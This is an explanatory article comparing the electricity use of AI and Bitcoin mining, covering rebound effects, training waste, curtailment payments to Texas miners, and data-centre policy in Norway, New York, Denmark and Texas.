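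Without that protection, a utility may ask regulators to let it recover the money from its other customers, so households could end up paying for unused substations. Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, expects some utilities to do so if the AI boom collapses. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that long-distance transmission lines would remain useful in many circumstances, and that new power stations could serve other customers if there were enough demand. But he said much of the local equipment for data centres that had closed would be "probably mostly unnecessary".

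## Is AI's electricity use wasteful in the way mining's is said to be?

AI can waste electricity, but not in the way Bitcoin mining does. When mining machines become more efficient, Bitcoin's protocol makes mining harder, and miners use about as much electricity as before. An AI company that finds a way to do a task with less electricity saves money. AI's total electricity use is still rising, however, and this difference between the two doesn't show whether either is worth the electricity it uses.

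### How the comparison began

Alex de Vries-Gao spent years estimating Bitcoin's electricity use before publishing an analysis of AI's in October 2023. In an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, he said that using a chatbot to answer all nine billion of Google's daily searches would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. He said this wouldn't happen, because the servers would cost $100 billion and manufacturers couldn't supply them in time. But he wanted people to ask whether they needed AI at all, as critics had long asked about Bitcoin.

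The podcast *Energy use and AI with Alex de Vries, Digiconomist* covers another of de Vries-Gao's forecasts, that AI's share of the world's electricity use could grow from almost nothing to half a percent within five years. It reached that share in 2025. Bitcoin's electricity use had grown almost as fast, but de Vries-Gao saw no other similarities between the two.

Others thought the comparison made AI look worse than it was. In June 2024 the journalist Kyle Orland argued in Ars Technica that most of the growth in data centres came before the AI boom. Orland expected AI's electricity use to follow its economic usefulness, much as Bitcoin's follows the coin's price. Two months later GiovanH quoted Orland in an essay that called the comparison with cryptocurrency "extremely natural" but put the two technologies "in completely different leagues".

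Cryptocurrency writers complained that AI's electricity use drew less criticism than Bitcoin's. In CoinDesk's *Why AI's Energy Use Isn't Demonized Like Bitcoin's* (2024), the columnist George Kaloudis suggested that AI had richer companies and better public relations behind it, and that people worried about their jobs had no time to worry about electricity. He also conceded that ordinary people could see what AI was for. He expected electricity to become a main argument against AI eventually, but not soon.

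Less than two years later, Slaughter and Irwin (2026) described protests against data centres across the United States and politicians of both parties drafting bills. Paradigm, a firm that invests in cryptocurrency, published their article, *Green Mining, Stable Grids*, in February 2026. They think anger about AI is unfairly spreading to Bitcoin, which is nearly the reverse of Kaloudis's complaint.

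A commentator in Crowdfund Insider's *Web3 Thoughts of the Week* accuses corporate critics of Bitcoin of going quiet because they now have money in AI. That may well be true of some, but it doesn't apply to de Vries-Gao, who has criticised both, and a critic's hypocrisy about AI wouldn't make mining less wasteful.

### Expensive by design

GiovanH writes that blockchain technology is "designed to be energy intensive". Slaughter and Irwin, who defend Bitcoin, use nearly the same words. They can agree on this because the energy use protects the record of transactions.

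Each article gets a detail wrong. The protocol issues the same number of coins however much miners spend, so GiovanH is wrong that the expense creates the coins' scarcity. The number of new coins halves every few years. Slaughter and Irwin say this of the energy needed to find a winning guess, but by Cambridge's estimates the electricity behind each block more than tripled between 2019 and 2025.

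A formula in GiovanH's essay helps to show how mining and AI differ:

electricity per year = tasks per year × calculations per task × electricity per calculation

In Bitcoin mining, each task is to produce a block, and the protocol keeps blocks coming at a steady rate. More efficient machines use less energy per computation, but the difficulty then rises, so each block takes correspondingly more computation.

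Nothing in AI forces the number of calculations up in this way. Google was able to cut the electricity used for a median Gemini prompt 33-fold in a year and still give people their answers. Developers often choose to use more calculations, as in models that reason at length before they reply. Unlike miners, who win fewer blocks if they make fewer guesses, developers can stop adding calculations when the answers no longer improve enough to justify the cost.

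### Why efficiency hasn't lowered AI's total

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reported better efficiency in 2026, but growth outweighed the gains. According to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026), Google's electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, exceeding the highest growth de Vries-Gao modelled in 2023. Microsoft's chief sustainability officer told Axios that the company aims to reduce "the intensity of each unit of growth", which it could do while using more electricity every year.

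Before the AI boom, data centres' workload grew by 340% while their electricity use grew by 20% to 70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Their electricity use per unit of work therefore fell by 61% to 73%. In the same comparison, cryptocurrency mining's electricity use rose from 4 TWh to between 100 and 150 TWh.

The usual explanation for AI's growth is the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found new uses for the cheaper steam power. De Vries-Gao told Scientific American that efficiency raises demand and so doesn't really save energy in the end. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) discusses the paradox in the debate about AI. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson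 and Sokolov, 2026) claims that every tenfold fall in the cost of AI expands its market more than tenfold.

That may be true of AI so far, but it isn't a law. As *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out, a rebound requires elastic demand as well as better efficiency. Demand is elastic if a 1% fall in price makes people buy over 1% more. If electricity were the only cost and elasticity stayed constant, then

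new electricity use ÷ old use = (new electricity per task ÷ old electricity per task)^(1 − elasticity)

Halving the electricity per task would have these effects:

| Elasticity of demand | Tasks people pay for | Total electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% more | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as many | No change |
| 1.2 | 130% more | Rises by 15% |

Mining behaves like the middle row whatever customers want, because miners as a group earn the same revenue however many guesses they make.

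Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for AI itself. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects estimates for rented cloud computers, the nearest substitute. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 in 2013, when the market was young. More recent studies found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different types of machine, and about 0.5 in another part of the market. If AI customers resemble today's cloud customers, efficiency does save electricity, though less than it would if demand stayed the same.

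Electricity is also a small part of AI's cost, 4.8% in Buterin's table. Halving electricity use would lower the full cost by 2.4%, which wouldn't attract many new customers. The rebound probably comes mainly from improvements that save chips as well as electricity, such as smaller models that do the same work. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of text of a given quality fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between 2021 and 2024.

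Demand for AI rose sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, which is cited as evidence that cheaper tokens increase demand. But demand was already growing quickly because models were improving, more people were trying them, and investors were paying part of the cost, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from cheaper tokens.

Efficiency could also become harder to improve. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that hardware and data centres are approaching physical limits. That is plausible for cooling, where the best sites have little overhead left to remove. It's less convincing for chips, since Litowitz and colleagues calculate that generating a token takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Engineers may never get near that minimum, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

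### Rivals training similar models

AI companies also use electricity to compete with each other, which looks more like mining. GiovanH's second essay describes a "land rush" in which companies train similar models, keep the results secret and hope that their rivals' investments fail. Some models are obsolete before anyone uses them. The essay also quotes a 2019 paper by Strubell and two co-authors, who wrote that research and development multiplies the cost of training a model by thousands, because developers retrain it repeatedly to test their ideas.

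Litowitz and colleagues estimate that running finished models took 60% to 70% of AI's electricity in 2024, which leaves 30% to 40% for training. If the same shares applied in 2025, training took between 47 and 62 TWh of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used. If four equal companies did all of that training and one would have been enough, the other three would have wasted 35 to 47 TWh, or 23% to 30% of the 155 TWh.

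That is a lot, but it probably overstates the waste, because rival models aren't identical, and competition lowers prices for customers and gives companies a reason to improve. A second miner's guesses produce no extra coins, though they do make Bitcoin harder to attack. A duplicate model that nobody uses provides no such protection, so the comparison doesn't always favour AI.

AI companies can also spend more than they earn for longer than miners can, because investors hope for future returns. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Axios that the boom could slow if investment continues to outpace demand. People in the industry ask critics to wait a few years, an argument Acemoglu finds "not completely convincing" but doesn't rule out.

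Running a trained model also wastes electricity, however little, when it produces an answer the user didn't want. GiovanH objects to Google putting AI answers above search results that people wanted to read for themselves. At GiovanH's figures of 3 Wh per answer and 100,000 searches a second, these answers would use about 9.5 TWh a year. At the 0.24 Wh that Google later reported for a median Gemini prompt, they would use under 0.8 TWh a year. Neither per-answer figure is a direct measurement of search summaries.

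Companies also use large general models for jobs that small ones could do. In tests that GiovanH quotes, answering 1,000 questions produced about 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide with the most efficient specialised models and 10 grams with general-purpose ones. Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental effects, told Axios, "You don't need a Hummer to go to the grocery store." He wants AI models to carry efficiency ratings, as cars do. Customers currently have little information about how efficient models are. VU Amsterdam's *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report energy use for training but not for everyday operation.

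An AI company could cut this kind of waste and still give its customers the same service, but an equivalent cut isn't possible under Bitcoin's present rules, because miners who spend less protect the network less.

### Dividing electricity by usefulness

GiovanH's test for waste is a ratio:

proportional cost = electricity used ÷ usefulness

Comparing electricity use with usefulness works well for two ways of doing the same job. GiovanH estimates that an image generator uses 3 to 7.5 Wh per picture. An illustrator who spends two or three hours at a 30-watt laptop uses 60 to 90 Wh. If the two pictures are equally good, we can compare these figures without measuring how useful the pictures are. The illustrator may switch to another task on the same laptop, so the generator doesn't necessarily lower anyone's electricity bill.

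Bitcoin and AI do different jobs, so comparing how wasteful they are requires judging how useful each is. GiovanH calls blockchain "almost worthless", which makes its ratio of electricity to usefulness enormous however little electricity mining uses. That judgement determines the result, and someone whose government might freeze their bank account would judge differently.

The ratio also fails for activities that do more harm than good. Their usefulness is negative, so their ratio is negative too, which makes them look better than every useful activity on the list.

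### One training run in bitcoin payments

GiovanH compares the electricity used by a Bitcoin payment, 488.90 kWh, with that used to train a small language model, 51,586 kWh. On those figures, 106 payments use as much electricity as the training run.

The arithmetic is right, but the essay calls 51,586 kWh the high end for training a model, even though it earlier gives figures of up to 5 million kWh for models like Llama. It also uses an average per payment, although skipping a payment saves almost none of that electricity. A fairer comparison is with the whole network, which was drawing about 21.7 GW in December 2025.

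| Model | Electricity for training | Payments at 488.90 kWh | Equivalent time of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz-7B, GiovanH's example | 51,586 kWh | 106 | 9 seconds |
| BLOOM, GPUs only | 433,196 kWh | 886 | 72 seconds |
| Llama 3, larger version, at full power | 4.48 million kWh | 9,200 | 12 minutes |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 310 million kWh | 634,000 | 14 hours |

Training Grok 4 took about 6,000 times as much electricity as GiovanH's example. It was one of the largest training runs with a public estimate, but it still used less electricity than Bitcoin mining uses in a day.

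GiovanH also argued that AI uses most of its electricity at the start, in training, while Bitcoin's use never ends. That was a reasonable description of a model that few people used. But running finished models now takes most of AI's electricity, so AI also uses a large amount continuously.

Since 2024, the electricity figure for a chatbot answer has fallen from GiovanH's 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh, but a message to a coding agent uses 150 Wh by Hausfather's estimate. The electricity attributed to one Bitcoin payment is enough for 163,000 chatbot answers at the older figure or 1.6 million at the newer one, but only about 3,300 coding-agent messages, which Hausfather sends in less than six months.

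The totals have changed the most since GiovanH put AI's electricity use at 9 to 15 TWh a year and concluded that "crypto outspends AI enormously". The IEA's later figures imply at least six times as much for 2024, and by the end of 2025 AI and Bitcoin were using the same amount of electricity.

### What the electricity buys

People who value Bitcoin usually know that it is inefficient. Nakamoto Institute's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* accepts "a dreadful reduction in computational efficiency" in exchange for a system that relies less on local laws, customs and language, so that strangers in different countries can deal with each other. Kaloudis says that payments nobody can block and savings that are hard to confiscate may seem pointless until someone needs them, at which point they matter more than anything else.

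Budish thinks this independence makes Bitcoin very expensive to secure. A bank doesn't need enough guards to defeat every possible robber, because the police can protect many banks at once and the threat of prison deters most people. Bitcoin relies on mining alone for this protection, and it needs as much mining to secure a small payment as a huge one.

Budish also doubts that people use Bitcoin mainly for independence. He cites Makarov and Schoar, who found that about 75% of Bitcoin's transaction volume since 2015 involved exchanges or similar businesses. Most of this was trading, and exchanges are the sort of trusted middlemen that Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary. In an earlier dataset, other researchers linked 46% of the transactions that didn't involve exchanges to illegal activity. These figures are good evidence of what people do with their coins but weaker evidence of what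 the coins are worth to them, because someone who keeps savings out of a government's reach may make no transactions for years.

Even if independence is very valuable, mining may not be. Ethereum also lets people make payments without a bank, and it hasn't used mining since the Merge. Supporters of mining therefore have to show what proof of work adds. They say that proof of stake gives too much power to people who already own a lot of coins. On the other hand, Budish and two co-authors found that some proof-of-stake systems can, under certain conditions, confiscate an attacker's deposit without penalising honest participants, which is impossible under rules like Bitcoin's.

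AI's usefulness is easier to measure, at least for particular jobs. Orland cites programmers who get twice as much done and customer-service workers who consult an AI assistant. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-service workers, such an assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%. Programmers' own impressions are less reliable. In a trial published by the research group METR in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

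GiovanH lists several objections that can't be answered with productivity figures: developers trained models on other people's work without permission, AI fills the internet with convincing but false text, and companies may use it to replace workers and keep the proceeds. The last problem gets worse as AI improves. Google's 2026 sustainability report highlights uses of AI such as autonomous vehicles and the expansion of solar power, but de Vries-Gao and Gamazaychikov told Axios that many such applications rely on fairly narrow models, not the giant ones behind most new data centres. AI companies reply that advances in the giant models eventually make many other applications possible.

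### Could mining do something useful?

If mining is wasteful because its calculations are useless, miners could instead compete by doing calculations that somebody wants, such as the matrix multiplication used in AI models. This approach is called "proof of useful work".

Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, uses a model to argue that the cost of an attack remains tied to the block reward, as it is in Bitcoin. A common objection is that an attacker could sell the useful results and so attack the network for free. But everyone else can sell their results too, and in the model competition passes the value of the block reward on to customers as a discount, which reduces what the attacker can earn from sales.

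Hull and Sattath show that the same discount can raise electricity use. They start with a market for useful calculations that uses 1 unit of electricity, alongside ordinary mining that uses *R* units. When mining switches to useful work, the reward subsidises those calculations, and people buy more of them. In their simplest version, where electricity is the only cost and demand is a straight line with a starting elasticity of *γ*, total use changes from

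1 + *R* to (1 + √(1 + 4*γR*)) ÷ 2

Electricity use rises if *γ* is greater than 1 + *R*. With *R* at 0.25 and *γ* at 3, it rises 20%, from 1.25 to 1.5 units, even though nobody makes useless guesses. With *γ* at 0.5, closer to recent estimates for cloud computing, it falls to about 1.11 units. Useful work may be a better use of electricity than guessing, but both totals are higher than the 1 unit that would remain if mining simply ended.

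### Worthless activities can keep running

An activity keeps using electricity as long as somebody pays for it, whether or not it does any good. GiovanH judged blockchain almost worthless in August 2024, yet Bitcoin was using much more electricity by the end of 2025. That judgment may have been right, but buyers of the coin either disagreed or didn't care, and miners kept collecting the reward.

Ethereum's mining ended in a day in 2022, even though people were still using the currency, because its developers had found another way to secure it.

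Someone who thinks Bitcoin is worthless can't conclude that its electricity use will end unless they also expect people to stop buying it. If AI were abandoned, its servers would keep running only if someone paid to use the chips for other work, and AI's usefulness is not evidence that such work exists.

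## Do power grids and governments treat AI and mining differently?

Grid operators mostly treat AI and mining alike. They need to know how much power a site will draw, when, and whether it can switch off in an emergency. Governments increasingly consider what the electricity is for, and they usually treat mining less favorably than AI.

### Getting paid to switch off

Miners say their demand is easier on a grid than AI's. TodayOnChain's *Exposing a dirty secret*, a summary of a CryptoSlate article, gives the usual argument that miners can stop instantly or use up surplus renewable power, while AI and streaming need constant power. The claim about mining is largely true, since a miner who stops for an hour loses only that hour's income.

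Curtailment means cutting demand because the grid is short of power or because the price is high. In Texas, miners can profit from it in several ways:

- A miner who has bought power in advance at a fixed price can switch off when the market price rises and receive credit for the unused power.
- ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, pays customers to stand ready to cut their demand, as it pays power stations to stand ready to produce more.
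- Texas divides much of the cost of its high-voltage lines according to how much each customer draws in four quarter-hours, the peaks of June, July, August and September. A miner who predicts these and switches off can avoid most of the next year's charge.

During a heatwave in July 2022, miners in Texas cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW, according to their trade association, the Texas Blockchain Council. That was a little over 1% of the state's demand. In August 2023 the mining company Riot Platforms received $31.7 million in power credits, while the 333 bitcoins it mined that month were worth about $9 million.

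Riot received another $31 million in credits in the third quarter of 2025, which helped lower its net power cost to 3.2 cents per kWh, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The credits equaled about a fifth of the $160.8 million in mining revenue Riot reported for that quarter. The data service OpenCapital puts the credits at $56.7 million for all of 2025 and $21 million for the first quarter of 2026.

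Other electricity customers pay for much of this. Electricity suppliers buy the resold power and share the cost of ERCOT's standby payments, and they recover both through bills. When miners avoid the charge for power lines, everyone else pays more because the lines still cost the same. Miners can fairly reply that the grid needs reserves anyway, and that customers save money if miners provide them more cheaply than power stations would.

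But when miners shut down during a heatwave, they only remove demand that they had added. This makes 1,000 MW of mining easier to accommodate than 1,000 MW of new demand that stays on, but no safer for the grid than having no new demand at all. Mining also raises electricity prices while it runs. A 2023 simulation by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for The New York Times found that mining had raised Texans' electricity bills by nearly 5%, or $1.8 billion a year.

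### What it costs to pause an AI chip

AI servers can switch off too, but their owners lose far more money by doing it. At the record-low mining revenue of December 2026, a new Antminer S21 XP earned 5.9 cents per kWh. An H100 GPU rented out at $2.74 an hour uses about 1.2 kWh an hour, including cooling, so it earns about $2.28 per kWh, nearly 40 times as much. The miner therefore gains by stopping when wholesale electricity costs more than $59 per megawatt-hour, and the GPU's owner when it costs more than about $2,280. Prices in Texas only occasionally go that high.

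AI operators can cut their power use without stopping altogether. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, describe a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software slowed or paused less urgent jobs when the grid was under stress. Power use fell by 25% for three hours, and the service stayed within its quality targets. The software also sent some users' queries to data centres in other regions, which helps the local grid but increases electricity use at those data centres.

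The trial took place in Phoenix in 2025 on a cluster of only 256 GPUs. If their servers drew as much power as the busy one at Brookhaven, the saving was about 63 kilowatts, or roughly one sixteen-thousandth of what the Texas miners switched off in 2022. The saving also depended on having work that could wait, and a data centre that mainly answers live requests has less of it.

In August 2025 Google went beyond trials and announced agreements with two American utilities to reduce its machine-learning demand when their grids are under strain. It had done this during three such events in Nebraska the year before. The announcement included no figure in megawatts, so the reductions are hard to compare with those from mining.

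Tanner and colleagues cite a Duke University estimate that the American grid could accommodate roughly 100 GW more data centres without new power stations if they limited their use during the few hours of highest demand. These data centres would give up about half a percent of their yearly electricity. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks in power lines, so a particular site might still be unable to connect.

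CryptoSlate's contrast between flexible mining and constant AI is therefore too simple, though miners have much more practice at switching off and lose much less when they do. Riot is turning to AI despite the payments. Kansal (2025), in *Riot Platforms bets on AI-era data centers as Bitcoin windfall boosts earnings*, reports that the company has begun developing 112 MW of data-centre capacity in Corsicana, Texas.

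### The same electricity at different hours

Two sites can use the same amount of electricity in a year but affect emissions and prices differently, depending on when they use it. When demand rises, the grid operator turns to the cheapest power station with spare capacity, called the marginal power station, which changes from hour to hour. On a windy night it may be a wind farm that would otherwise have to cut its output, and on a hot evening it may be an old gas plant that runs only a few weeks a year.

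Here is a year on an imaginary grid:

| Conditions | Hours | Marginal power station | Emissions per kWh | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus wind or sun | 1,500 | Wind or solar farm | 0 g | $5 |
| Ordinary | 6,500 | Efficient gas plant | 400 g | $35 |
| Power is scarce | 760 | Old gas plant | 650 g | $250 |

A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh, causes about 309,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and pays $42.5 million. A second site uses the same amount over the year, but switches off whenever power is scarce and draws 109.5 MW the rest of the time. It causes about 285,000 tonnes and pays $25.7 million. Avoiding the worst hours cuts its bill by 40% but its emissions by only 8%, because a kWh in those hours costs about seven times as much as at other times but causes only about 60% more emissions. On a grid where coal plants meet extra demand at night, moving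 demand from the evening to the night could raise emissions.

A site here that ran only on surplus wind and solar power would be idle for 83% of the year. Neither AI companies nor miners can easily afford that, because idle machines don't earn back what they cost. Miners can use surplus power when it is available, but most also want to run at other times.

This is also why average energy mixes don't settle the question. TodayOnChain reports that sustainable energy supplies 52.4% of the electricity used by Bitcoin mining and 42% of that used by data centres, but these percentages don't show which power stations would produce less if either stopped.

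### Norway tries to separate them

Norway has tried harder than most countries to treat mining differently from AI. In June 2025 its government announced a temporary ban on new data centres that mine with the most power-intensive technology. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, said that mining used a lot of power and brought communities few jobs and little income (Rasmussen, 2025, *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining*).

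Tung defended the distinction that December in a letter to parliament, Stortinget's *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre* (2025). Norwegians would go on using AI, Tung wrote, and if Norway and the rest of Europe didn't host the computers, countries with other laws and security interests would. Tung opposed a licensing system for all data centres, partly because the law doesn't define social usefulness and ideas about it change. In the letter, Tung treated only the distinction between mining and everything else as clear.

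Parliament largely agreed. On 12 March 2026 it asked the government for a bill to ban new mining centres but declined to introduce licences for all data centres, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*. Five months later the government still hadn't delivered the ban, and nine operators were mining at 13 data centres, as Kristiansen (2026) reported in *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget*.

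Then Norway began to run short of power for AI as well. In November 2026 the energy minister said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every data centre that wanted to come. News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026) reports that the government plans to require licences for all data centres by autumn 2027 and is unlikely to give any to miners, because it doesn't consider mining beneficial to society. *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the government hasn't decided which other data centres will qualify, but may follow Denmark, which has defined a socially useful data centre in law.

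Norway's grid operator, Statnett, has stopped reserving capacity for new data centres, whatever they are used for. The pause will end by 1 August 2027 and also covers pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026).

None of this removes much demand. Nine data centres used about 1.5 TWh for mining in 2025, out of 3.3 TWh for all Norwegian data centres, according to Sævold (2026), in *Nkom-rapport*. A ban on new mines would not reduce that existing use. Closing every existing mine would free about 170 MW on average. But data centres with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW already have approval, in addition to the 800 MW now operating, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Companies can also get around the pause by generating their own power from gas.

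If Norway banned mining, the freed capacity would probably go to another user. One of the country's largest mining sites, at Tydal, has already stopped mining, and its owner, Bitdeer, had announced plans to convert it to AI. Most of the mining would move abroad, since a Norwegian ban wouldn't change Bitcoin's reward. Because nearly all of Norway's electricity comes from hydropower and wind, that move could raise emissions unless Norway exported the electricity it saved and other countries burned less gas.

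### New York's two moratoriums

New York restricted some mining in 2022 and large data centres in 2026. The mining law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in November 2022, barred the state for two years from issuing new permits to fossil-fuel power stations that supply mining on the same site. Supporters feared that miners would revive old power stations and make the state miss its climate targets. The moratorium expired in November 2024.

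New York's restriction on mining was narrower than people often assume, because miners could still buy electricity from the grid. It probably prevented some on-site gas burning, but anyone it blocked could mine elsewhere in New York or in another state.

On 14 July 2026 Hochul signed an order that pauses environmental permits for new data centres of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that she cited utility bills, water and noise. The order also mentions the danger Lovins described, that of stranded assets such as power lines built for customers who never arrive or soon leave (isoclivecivic, *New York State E.O. 62*, 2026).

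The order covers sites that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock, and exempts projects whose applications were already complete, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Mines don't provide these services in the usual sense, so the order may not apply to new ones. In May, the town of Oneonta instead imposed a 12-month moratorium on both AI data centres and mining. This is one of many restrictions listed by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that thinks fears about data centres are exaggerated.

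New York's order delays demand, and some of it may go to other states. As of May 2026, projects seeking nearly 12 GW were waiting for a grid connection, with more than 8 GW of it added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Not all of that was likely to be built. Tung's letter notes that Norwegian developers seem to apply in several places at once, and if New York's do the same, the queue counts some demand more than once.

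### Where the demand goes

In March 2026 Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, stopped accepting new connection projects of any kind, not only data centres, for three months to get an overview of demand, DK Havenergi (2026) reported. Requests had reached 60 GW, including 14 GW from data centres, while Danish demand peaks at about 7 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*. Denmark has since put data centres behind hospitals, households and charging stations in the queue, InternetUA reports.

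The Next Web (2026) warned in May that companies would respond by building in Sweden and Norway instead. It cited Dublin, where a pause that began in 2021 lasted more than two years and sent investment to other European markets. Six months after the warning, Norway had its own pause. AI companies, like miners, can move to another country, but they run out of places to go if enough countries impose pauses.

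Texas is trying to keep the electricity demand from AI and mining while controlling when it occurs. Under a 2025 state law, AI and mining sites of 75 MW or more that connect after the end of 2025 must let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency before it blacks out other customers. This barely changes their yearly electricity use, but it makes AI data centers provide some of the flexibility that miners have been selling.

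### Taxing them at different rates

Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), proposed separate taxes in *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging and Tax Policy Can Help* (2024):

| | Tax for climate damage | Including local air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 4.7 cents per kWh | 8.9 cents per kWh |
| Data centres | 3.2 cents per kWh | 5.2 cents per kWh |

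Under this proposal, data centres would pay less because they tend to be in places with cleaner electricity. Unlike Norway's plan, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether AI is more useful than Bitcoin. It is only advice to governments.

The tax's effects on mining and AI would differ much more than its rates. If miners pay 5 cents per kWh, a worldwide tax of 4.7 cents would lower the ceiling on their electricity use from 136 to 70 TWh a year at bitcoin's early December price, and a tax of 8.9 cents would lower it to 49 TWh. For AI operators paying the same 5 cents, even the higher data-centre tax would add only about 5% to full costs, so most would probably pay it and keep operating.

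That holds only if most countries take part. If one country taxed mining alone, miners there would leave and miners elsewhere would take their place, as happened after China's ban. Hebous and Vernon therefore call for governments to coordinate.

Charging different rates is also difficult. Norway's parliament decided in its 2019 budget that miners shouldn't get the reduced electricity tax for data centres. When the tax authority consulted on the change, respondents objected that it would be technically difficult and might amount to illegal state aid, according to a government letter published by Stortinget (2026). Some sites do both kinds of work. At eight Norwegian data centres, mining used between 30% and 100% of the electricity, according to a parliamentary committee's report, Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026). The owner of a mixed site would have good reason to underreport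 mining, and the main electricity meter doesn't measure the two uses separately.
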